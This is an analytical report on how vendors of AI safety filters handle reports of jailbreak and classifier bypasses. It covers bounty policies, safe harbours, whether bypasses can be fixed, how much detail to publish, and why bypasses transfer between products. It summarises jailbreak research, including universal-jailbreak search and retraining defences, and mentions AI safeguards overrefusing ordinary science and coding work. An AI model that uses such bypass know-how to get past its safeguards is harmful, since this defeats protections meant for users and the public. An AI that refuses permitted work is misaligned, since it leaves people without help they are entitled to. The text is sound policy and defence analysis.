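Larger filter vendors have decided case by case whether to accept bypass reports. Microsoft classified Mindgard's findings as vulnerabilities, while Meta closed Trendyol's report as "informative". Microsoft's published severity table may help explain its decision. According to Piao and colleagues, the table describes one category of AI flaw as inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model". That description fits a repeatable bypass of a classifier fairly well, but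 not a one-off miss.

These examples come from three companies and don't establish a norm for the rest of the market. They do show that a vendor can leave a lot unsettled if it lists a product as in scope but doesn't define what counts as a failure of that product.

### Should bypasses be out of scope?

Vendors reasonably worry about the number of reports they could receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A vendor that paid for each jailbreak could spend a great deal on what may be one underlying weakness.

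Ordinary software projects already face a similar problem. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure advocacy group disclose.io, reports that open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports of AI-discovered flaws because they needed more time to design patches. Those reports mostly described real, fixable bugs. A channel for bypasses would also attract reports from people who had seen a filter miss something once.

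Bug bounties typically treat vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause as duplicates and pay once for all of them, as Anthropic does under the May 2026 version of its public bounty policy. The cause may be hard to identify in a classifier, where two methods that look different may exploit the same gap in the training data. A vendor could still group reports by whether one change to the filter stops them all, although it would often know this only after making the change.

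OpenAI has argued that model flaws do not fit well in bounty programs because they are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. This is a fair reason not to promise payment for every report, but a weak reason to refuse reports, because a vendor that cannot completely fix a bypass can still warn its customers, watch for the method in its traffic, or change its claims about the product.

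The argument that some errors are expected is better, since a single miss, like the spam filter's, isn't necessarily a defect. But a vendor can compare a reported method's success rate with the product's normal error rate. Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 2.5% of the attacks in Meta's own test set. A method that got past it half the time, the rate OpenAI requires for prompt injections, would succeed twenty times as often as the average attack in that set, too often to reasonably be called expected behaviour.

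One drawback of a fixed threshold, raised in the forum post, is that a terrorist group would need only one success. This objection is strong for weapons but weaker for an ordinary content filter.

Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter. In their view, what's new with AI is that people expect it to do more to prevent harm. The comparison helps explain why model developers resist bypass reports, since they can reasonably say that their models are general tools and that jailbreaks are misuse. A filter vendor can't say this, because it sells harm prevention. If its policy excludes repeatable bypasses, it excludes failures at the product's purpose.

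An unpaid reporting channel with a named contact, a promised reply and a definition of a repeatable failure would meet most of the need at little cost, so filter vendors don't necessarily have to pay for bypasses. Vendors with such a channel could still close reports of single misses without investigating each one.

### What binds the finder

Testing a safety product often means breaking somebody's rules. A finder may have to send harmful requests to a hosted service whose terms of use forbid them, and could then lose the account or, in principle, be sued. Safe harbours are meant to remove this fear. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others, which works out at only about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five.

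Even a policy with a safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. It invites people to email it about jailbreaks but excludes adversarial testing of its models from the policy's scope, so it is unclear whether the safe harbour covers the testing needed to produce those reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same gap across the industry.

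HiddenLayer makes a broader promise, authorising research under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws and waiving any terms of service that would interfere with it. In return, the finder must report within 24 hours, stick to the listed products and give at least 90 days' written notice before telling anyone else. HiddenLayer normally gives other vendors 60 days.

A vendor can waive only its own legal claims, as stated in HiddenLayer's policy. This limits the protection for a finder who tests a third-party filter through a company's public chatbot. The filter's vendor may welcome the test, but the company that runs the chatbot and the developer of its underlying model have not promised to waive their claims. It is safest to test the filter alone, on one's own account or a downloaded copy, though such a test can't show whether the whole application would have failed.

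CISA and its partners suggest a clause that would help a little. In it, a supplier promises to take no legal action itself and to make its authorisation known if a third party sues the finder. Their guide also advises suppliers to set the widest possible scope, not to restrict participation by nationality or age, and to avoid blanket NDAs, including those that an outside bounty platform might impose. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties depart from the advice on NDAs. However, the guide does not mention AI and may not have been written with reports that contain instructions for a weapon in mind.

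The guide is also voluntary. As *Policy Pulse* points out, it changes no statute under which prosecutors could charge a researcher.

Vendors have legal worries too, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that these give them a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave may well be right, but they don't show that any company has ignored a report for this reason. Doing so would also be a poor tactic, because the finder still has a copy of the email, and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated it.

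### Legal duties to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to apply to a third-party filter. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

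The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which on a plain reading could include a bypass. But the duty starts with evidence of malicious exploitation, so a finder's private report would not trigger it. The vendor of a downloadable filter might never obtain such evidence, because it doesn't see its customers' traffic. The Act covers products, and online services mainly where a product depends on them, so a filter sold only as a cloud service may fall outside it.

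CISA notes that the Act also requires suppliers operating in the EU to maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy. That duty applies from December 2027. It should reduce the number of vendors with no reporting channel, but a company could comply with a policy that doesn't mention missed detections.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of frontier models, so a company that makes only filters has no duties under it. Those developers must report to the state any critical safety incident, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone. A jailbreak that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has misused would not normally qualify.

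## Can a bypass be fixed?

Google and OpenAI both defend excluding jailbreaks from their bounties partly on the ground that such flaws have no discrete fix. If bypasses often cannot be patched, a disclosure process built around a patch makes little sense for them. But people use the word "fixed" for four different results:

- The filter blocks the exact text in the finder's report.
- The filter blocks the reported method, whatever request an attacker uses it for.
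- The filter blocks the whole class of related methods, including variants that nobody has reported.
- No bypass remains.

An ordinary software patch removes the faulty code, so every malformed file that relied on it stops working, whether or not anyone reported that file. Blocking the exact text of one bypass achieves far less. When the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, its researchers expected developers to have blocked widely circulated prompts word for word, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the new prompts worked on two of the four models.

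Vendors can usually block a reported method within days or weeks. Blocking a whole class of methods is harder, and harder to confirm, because nobody can list all the variants in advance. Nobody has shown that any widely used filter is free of bypasses.

### What a vendor or deployer can change

The most direct repair is to retrain the classifier. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how long this takes at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail to banks and other businesses. Each new threat used to take its staff from a few days to a couple of weeks, and they could handle three or four a month. Since April 2026 an automated system has done most of the work, in 16 to 24 hours per threat.

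The process starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, or a kind of harmful content the classifier never learned to recognise, and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training texts. For a new technique, they apply it to requests from ten categories of harm, so that the classifier learns to recognise the technique as well as the reported text. Half of the training texts are harmless, because a classifier trained on the technique only in attacks would learn to block everyone who writes in that style. The system then checks the labels, increases the share of texts like those the current classifier gets wrong, retrains the classifier and tests the result.

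Over two months, the system shipped updates for 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, and the count shows that the updates met the company's own standard for release, but not how long they worked against attackers who adapted.

Retraining can also make a classifier forget what it learned earlier, which would reopen old bypasses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that its developers updated on ten attacks in turn. The guardrail still recognised the earlier attacks, although some attacks took more training than others.

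A vendor or customer can lower the threshold immediately, without any training, but this causes more false alarms and is an imprecise way to fix a bypass. If a method makes an attack score as low as a friendly greeting, no usable threshold will stop the attack.

A company can also add another layer, such as a filter on the model's answers in addition to the one on its prompts. It can install another vendor's filter without waiting for the first vendor to act. If each filter misses one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if they tend to miss the same attacks, the second filter adds almost no protection. Timm and colleagues recommend filtering both prompts and answers, but warn against relying on filters alone, since attackers can often get past software that reads only text.

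Finally, a company can leave the filter as it is and reduce what an attacker gains by getting past it. It can cut an assistant's access to customer records, require a person to approve the assistant's actions, or put a less capable model behind the filter. Anthropic does something similar when it passes blocked Fable 5 requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Limits on access and actions also help against unreported bypasses, but usually only the deployer can impose these limits.

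A retrained classifier protects every customer of a hosted service at once, but a company that runs downloaded weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained classifier) has to install a new file. Some companies never will, so they stay vulnerable to a bypass that may be fixed for hosted customers in a day.

One advantage of holding the weights is that a company can retrain the classifier or change its threshold on its own machines. But it has to know about the bypass first, and retraining also requires examples, which a public advisory would normally leave out.

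### How well the repairs hold

The best-known fix is the classifier Anthropic trained after the US government's action against Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "independently verified" this result. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Amazon had bypassed, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure is therefore best treated as Anthropic's own measurement.

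Even a 99% block rate may not stop a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The vendor of a hosted service can notice the failed attempts and close the account, but the vendor of a downloaded filter never sees them. For Fable 5, the remaining 1% matters little if Anthropic is right about what gets through, but a filter guarding something more dangerous would need a higher block rate or another layer of protection.

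There is more disagreement about whether vendors can fix a whole class of bypasses. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

They are probably thinking of an experiment in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, which the researchers used to retrain Llama Guard 2, a downloadable filter from Meta. Averaged over three models, the success rate of the six strategies fell by 99.6%. For variants the filter had not seen in training, it fell by 93.6%, with only a minimal increase in refusals of harmless requests.

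This is good evidence, from the kind of filter that companies download, that a defender can block much more than the reported text. But a 93.6% reduction still leaves about one in sixteen of the previously successful variants working. The researchers also chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep trying new ones against the updated filter. Their approach also assumes that the defender learns of successful attacks soon after they happen. A vendor that never sees its customers' traffic would depend on finders to report these attacks, so it has more reason than most to accept their reports.

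Anthropic's own testing suggests that a redesign can weaken a class of attacks without eliminating it. Its earlier classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and testers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers then found 2 in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate, although two successes are too few to be sure of the difference. The one bypass that worked on every test question took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four found earlier. The redesign raised computing costs by about half. Testers in the bounty programme found no bypass that worked on every question against the next, cheaper version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

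Google's description fits the initial work of building strong safeguards. Timm and colleagues, who include Gleave, attribute the most robust safeguards they tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Once a company has those layers, it can usually update them within days or weeks to block a reported method. There will be exceptions, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

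### Do known methods keep working on new models?

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI flaws, tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released with its strongest safeguards. The trend suggests that Anthropic has blocked most, though not all, of the known methods.

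The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot convert the counts into failure rates, and does not say how severe the successful jailbreaks were. Part of the drop may come from Fable 5's wider safety margin, which blocks more requests of every kind. 0DIN sells a scanner that runs this kind of test, so it benefits if customers believe that old jailbreaks persist. That gives it no obvious motive to exaggerate Anthropic's improvement, so the downward trend is probably more reliable than Hall's warning.

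FAR.AI compared models from different developers. Its researchers broke public jailbreaks down into 67 components and recombined them automatically. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. They then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one by random search.

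| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The researchers also left out potentially stronger attacks that adapt to the target's responses, so a zero in the table does not mean that no bypass remains. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

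Grok's results also show that a repair can be narrow. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The developer had apparently made one subject safer without blocking the methods themselves.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that every weakness the researchers found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. The two models with no universal jailbreaks support this, since they withstood the same combinations. The claim that a bypass cannot be patched is wrong for this set of attacks. However, all four models rely on safeguards built by their own developers, and a third-party filter that cannot read a model's internal activations may not be able to match the best of those safeguards.

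### Vassilev's incompleteness argument

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. His proof, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. In a typical response, Resilient Cyber wrote that better engineering cannot remove the limit on guardrails because it is "a mathematical property".

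*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from three premises. The first is that every decision an AI system makes is a computation. The second is that a guardrail is a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The third is that any policy rules out infinitely many prompts, since an attacker can always lengthen a disallowed prompt with harmless text.

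The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".

1. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many disallowed prompts.
2. Now imagine a program that searches through disallowed prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, and then outputs the prompt in question.
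3. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus room to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the program ever finished, it would output a prompt that, according to the proof it had just found, no program so short can output. So it never finishes, and the checker never accepts any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

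This establishes that every checker leaves some truths about disallowed prompts unproven. Those truths concern the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, which a filter doesn't need to compute in order to block the prompt. A filter that blocked every prompt would have no bypass, yet it would be equally unable to prove these truths. Concluding that some attack will get through therefore requires a further argument. Vassilev argues informally that language is endlessly ambiguous and rules are finite, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

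His version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has another weakness. It divides into two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false, so a checker that fails to prove it hasn't missed anything.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is more relevant than Vassilev's result to a small filter in front of a large model, because it establishes a limit on filtering itself. It considers filters that run much faster than the model they protect, and relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. If such puzzles exist, there can be a model and a supply of harmful prompts that the model understands but that no much faster prompt filter can tell from innocent ones. However, the result shows only that such a model can exist, and the proof uses a model constructed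 for the purpose.

Practical experience supports the conclusion better than either theorem does. Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with most of the leading developers, that the team had broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although attacks had become much harder.

But the existence of a bypass does not determine the cost of finding it. Vassilev's theorem applies equally to Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, whose estimated costs in FAR.AI's test differ by a factor of more than 200. Vassilev accepts this point, writing that his proof gives attackers no recipe and that updating the rules makes their task harder. In NIST's announcement of the proof, he describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and recommends constant testing, continuous updates and limits on the damage from a successful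 attack. All of this assumes that individual bypasses can be found and closed.

### The price of a wider margin

When attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate blocks many innocent requests for each additional attack stopped. Suppose a filter screens one million requests, 100 of them malicious. In response to a bypass report, the vendor widens the margin, which raises the detection rate from 90% to 99% and the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The filter then stops 9 more attacks but blocks about 9,000 more innocent requests.

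| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 99 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 1 |
| Innocent requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Malicious share of all blocked requests | 1 in 12 | 1 in 102 |

The vendor catches 9 more attacks but blocks about 9,000 more innocent requests, or 1,000 for each additional attack. This may be worthwhile if the attacks seek instructions for a biological weapon, but almost certainly isn't if they would only make a shop's chatbot print an insult. Reviewing blocked requests by hand also becomes harder, since nearly all of them are now innocent.

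The harm from mistaken refusals depends on who uses the system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one demanding test because its safeguards flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Few ordinary users would see a rate close to that, but a research laboratory might. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris makes the same complaint about the June classifier, because coding and debugging are defenders' daily work.

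A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through, as Anthropic managed between two generations of its safeguards. Such improvements take time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks spent rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it to allow more harmless biology questions. A vendor in a hurry can block a reported method first and reduce false alarms later, but in the meantime some of its customers' harmless requests will be blocked too.

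## How much does a description of a bypass give away?

Software advisories often describe a flaw in detail without including an exploit. Anthropic (2026) lists vulnerabilities that its Claude models found in open-source software, and one entry gives the file and line number of a memory error in the web server nginx. A company that runs nginx can tell from the entry whether it uses the affected code. An attacker still has to trigger the error and use it to take control of the machine, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

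AI is reducing the work needed to turn a description of a software vulnerability into a working exploit. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the company's researchers have built systems in which its Mythos Preview model turns vulnerabilities into exploits without human help, so a detailed software advisory gives away more than it once did. Many bypasses have always taken little work to reproduce from a description.

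### Ordinary language and exact strings

A reader who learns how to word requests to get past a filter can test the method by sending a message, without any programming skill. The reader also doesn't have to search for a bypass, which took 100 hours in one case involving Anthropic's redesigned classifiers.

Other bypasses are harder to reproduce from a description. Some depend on an exact string of characters that a program found by querying a model repeatedly. A reader who knows only that such a string exists would have to repeat the search, and the string may not work against other models. The finder can therefore describe such a bypass in considerable detail at little risk, as long as both the string and the search program stay private.

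In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they could not always match the original success rates when they implemented known attacks from papers and other public sources.

### A ladder of detail

Suppose a bank puts an invented filter called Porchlight in front of its customer chatbot, and a finder discovers that Porchlight 3 passes any text that mentions a lighthouse. The flaw is deliberately silly and matches no real technique. The finder can publish anything from the fact that a bypass exists to the chatbot's harmful answers.

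| Detail | Porchlight example | What the bank gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "A commercial filter has a repeatable bypass" | Very little, since it can't tell whether it is affected | Very little |
| Product | "Porchlight 3 has a repeatable bypass" | A reason to add a second filter, limit the chatbot's access to accounts and question the vendor | A target, and the knowledge that a search can succeed |
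| Broad class | "Porchlight 3 is too lenient about some topics" | Help in choosing a second filter without the same weakness | A narrower search |
| Mechanism | "Mentioning a lighthouse gets text through" | A temporary blocking rule, and something to look for in old logs | The whole bypass |
| Template | A message about lighthouses with a gap for the request | A ready-made test of its own system | A bypass that needs no skill and suits any request |
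| Exact inputs | The messages the finder sent | A way to check the finder's result and the vendor's fix | Messages to copy |
| Harmful outputs | The chatbot's answers | Evidence of how serious the failure was | The harmful content itself |

Once the bank knows which product is affected, it can take most precautions without knowing anything about lighthouses. But it needs to know the mechanism to find out whether anyone has already used the bypass. This is a good reason to tell some deployers more, in confidence, than the public is told.

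If a bypass is written in ordinary language, an attacker usually gains the most from learning how it works, but if it is an exact string, the attacker gains the most from the string itself.

Naming the broad class of a bypass gives away more when there are more classes. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts single-message jailbreaks into eight categories and 17 narrower types in a public taxonomy. An attacker who would otherwise divide their effort evenly among them could cut the search to about an eighth by learning the category, or a seventeenth by learning the type. Real attackers probably start with whatever worked last time, so they would often save less.

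A template or an exact input is most useful to a defender who can retrain the filter, since Peng and colleagues showed that one example of a strategy can be enough to do so. But an attacker with a language model can also produce variations from one example.

Harmful outputs come last because they help defenders least, though they are not always the most dangerous detail. Publishing an insult from the bank's chatbot does little damage, unlike publishing instructions for a weapon. A finder can often show how serious a failure was without publishing the outputs, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave did in their account of the xAI jailbreak.

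Details that are harmless separately can also reveal a bypass when combined. If the finder names only Porchlight 3, but the vendor's release notes for Porchlight 4 mention "better handling of coastal landmarks", a careful reader can work out most of the mechanism. *The Linux IOCTL Census* (2026), a database of commands that programs can send to parts of the Linux kernel, addresses the same problem in ordinary software. The public version lists the commands and the checks that guard them. It leaves out the combined data that would point to likely flaws, even though anyone could derive each row from the public source code.

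### The MLCommons release policy

MLCommons has the fullest written policy on what to publish about jailbreaks. For version 1.0 of its benchmark, released in October 2026, it applied twelve known attacks to 264 harmful requests and measured how much more often the attacks made eight downloadable models give unsafe answers. A benchmark compares products rather than reporting a flaw in one, but its makers end up with the same kind of dangerous material.

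MLCommons withheld the attack texts from an earlier version, citing only "cybersecurity norms". Maple and colleagues now set out which material they publish and which they reserve for authorised reviewers.

| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and its decline under attack | Each model's results for a particular kind of harm or category of attack |
| Results for each kind of harm and category of attack, averaged across models | The specific attacks used, the finished prompts and the code |
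| The scoring rules and the automated judge's error rates | The judge's component models, instructions and thresholds |

MLCommons publishes the names of products and broad classes of bypass, but not which class works best against which product. It intends to publish that too once it can state margins of error. Its automated judge currently flags 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe, so a detailed comparison could be badly wrong about a particular model. For weapons of mass harm, however, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models.

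They treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. They also judged material by the worst harm that could realistically follow from it, not by the typical harm. For each kind of harm, they considered:

- how severe and widespread it could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers lack information or physical materials
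- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

The question about materials is especially useful for assessing a bypass. Instructions add much more danger when an attacker lacks only knowledge than when the hard part is obtaining a rare ingredient.

Judging by the worst case can still lead to disclosure. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish those results in future versions.

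The rule is harder to apply to a filter with many customers. A bypass of Porchlight might expose a bank's chatbot to rude jokes and a laboratory's assistant to requests for weapon designs, and the finder may not know that the laboratory is a customer. A finder who always assumed the worst case would keep almost every mechanism secret. That seems right when the filter is on general sale, but it is a poor reason to withhold the product's name, because publishing the name helps both customers far more than it helps an attacker.

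MLCommons also has reason to keep its test prompts secret because developers could train their models on published prompts and raise their scores without making the models safer in general. Most finders don't have this reason for secrecy, since a finder who reports a bypass wants the vendor to train on the examples.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, has a more open policy. Its public release will include prompt templates and model answers, with placeholders for restricted names and procedural details. This probably removes most of the danger when the danger comes from the biological details. But a filter bypass is dangerous because of the wording around the request, which placeholders leave intact.

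### Who gets to see the rest?

Besides choosing how much to publish, a finder can give different people different amounts of detail. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of access:

- full public release
- public release with the dangerous parts removed
- controlled access for vetted outsiders
- delayed release, in which researchers announce at once what they are holding back and why

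Navaie proposes that a committee, including someone independent of the study, approve each restriction. Its members would record who could misuse the material and how, sign a public notice of the restriction, and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new. An independent finder would struggle to assemble two committees but would have no trouble setting a review date, which matters because restrictions without one easily become permanent.

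Two papers about weaknesses in leading models show how much current practice varies. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) notified no vendor before publishing *ADVERSA*, reasoning that the successful prompts relied on general strategies already in the literature and revealed no new technical vulnerability. The paper names those strategies but omits the exact prompts, which researchers can request from the author. The testing framework is public.

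These decisions don't fit together well. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, but the same wording could have helped Anthropic, Google and OpenAI test their safeguards. A vendor may know about a class of attack without knowing that a particular version of it works on its current model. Since the public framework is built to generate attacks, withholding the original prompts may not provide much protection.

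There is a reasonable case for not reporting every successful bypass. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks. It classifies most other weaknesses in safeguards as "behavioral flaws" and handles them separately. Even so, Owiredu-Ashley could have sent three emails with very little effort.

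Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, contacted the affected providers about each failure and sent them records of the prompts and responses. The public material consists of cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results. Peer reviewers and affected providers can get the full transcripts in confidence. This serves providers much better than *ADVERSA* does, but neither paper has an arrangement for deployers, who may need to know how a bypass works to search their logs for it.

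### How a cryptographic commitment works

Schwarz also offers reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment to the restricted files, so they can confirm that they all received the same unaltered material. A finder can publish a commitment to a secret report to prove later what it contained.

1. The finder writes the full report and adds a long string of random characters to the file.
2. The finder runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short "fingerprint". One common formula, SHA-3-512, produces 128 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.
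3. The finder publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file secret. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or to write a different file that has the same fingerprint.
4. Later, the finder gives the file to a reviewer or publishes it. Anyone who has the file can run the formula again and check that the fingerprints match.

The random characters prevent guessing. If the file contained only the sentence "Porchlight 3 passes text about lighthouses", an attacker could compute fingerprints for thousands of similar sentences until one matched.

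A matching fingerprint proves that the file has not changed since the finder made the commitment, but not that the bypass works or that nobody else found it earlier. A dishonest finder could also commit to ten contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

Anthropic publishes commitments for the software flaws its models find, and its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A new entry shows only a fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds its severity assessments after it reports the flaw, then adds the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger and are marked as withdrawn, which makes failed claims harder to hide.

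The dates are weaker evidence than the fingerprints because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company notes that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. To prove a date to a sceptic, a finder has to put the fingerprint where others can see it and timestamp it independently.

### Does secrecy protect weak claims?

*JailbreakBench* (2024) objects that many jailbreak studies are not reproducible, partly because researchers withhold their prompts. The project maintains a public collection of jailbreak prompts in response. The same problem applies to filters. If Porchlight's finder claims a 90% success rate but publishes no inputs, customers cannot check the figure, and many finders sell security testing, so they may benefit from a high one. Vendors' claims are also hard to verify. MLCommons (2026) points out that organisations test against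 different, unstated sets of attacks, so two filters that each catch 95% of attacks may not be equally good.

Published success rates need checking because some attempts to match them have failed, though the original claims may still be true. Maple and colleagues explain that studies define success differently and that newer models may resist older attacks. Someone with the original prompts and records could tell whether these differences or a mistake caused the mismatch.

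Independent checks of AI alignment research seem to be rare. Navaie examined ten papers in the field and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample was small and had a single assessor. The result also doesn't show that secrecy caused the lack of checks, since researchers may not replicate work even when everything is public.

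The main reply to the objection is that reviewers can check the evidence in confidence. MLCommons reserves its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers, who could in principle check far more than ordinary readers of an open paper. But the only such review that Maple and colleagues mention was by a member organisation, which examined the attack code. This reply works only if independent people use the confidential access and can publish their verdict.

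Anthropic's software programme is better evidence that confidential review can catch weak claims. By 2 November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, as real vulnerabilities. Anthropic engaged the firms, so a critic could question their independence. Their job was also easier than reviewing bypasses, because it is usually clearer whether a program has a memory error than whether a filter should have blocked a paragraph.

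A reviewer has to test a reported bypass of a hosted filter quickly, because once the classifier changes, the finder's saved records are the only evidence left. If the filter is downloadable, anyone who kept the old file can repeat the test years later.

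## When a bypass works on several products, who should be told, and by whom?

Cloudflare sells a filter called Guardrails that screens prompts and answers for its customers' AI applications. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Guardrails uses the classifier Llama Guard 3 8B, which Meta publishes for anyone to download. A bypass of Guardrails therefore probably works on other products that use the same classifier. Meta and the classifier's other users may never hear of the bypass if the person who finds it tells only Cloudflare.

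Software security has dealt with flaws in shared components for decades. Bypasses are harder to trace than those flaws because they can also work on products with no shared components.

### Why bypasses transfer

The simplest reason a bypass works on several products is that they share a classifier. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe the content moderation in Firewall for AI, a second Cloudflare product, as "built with Llama", Meta's family of models. Microsoft's model catalogue also offers customers Llama Guard 3, listed as Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*. A method that makes a classifier label an attack harmless will usually work wherever that classifier makes the decision, though each vendor chooses its own settings and may add other checks.

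Vendors can also train separate classifiers on similar data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine classifiers from six product families for one weakness, and linked it to an imbalance in two training datasets. Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard both had the weakness, although their makers have not fully described their training data. Two vendors may therefore need to make the same repair even if they have never shared code.

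Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrails from six makers. All ten did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. The most accurate overall, a version of Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects that the makers had trained on the public prompts. These results do not show that any single attack got past all ten guardrails.

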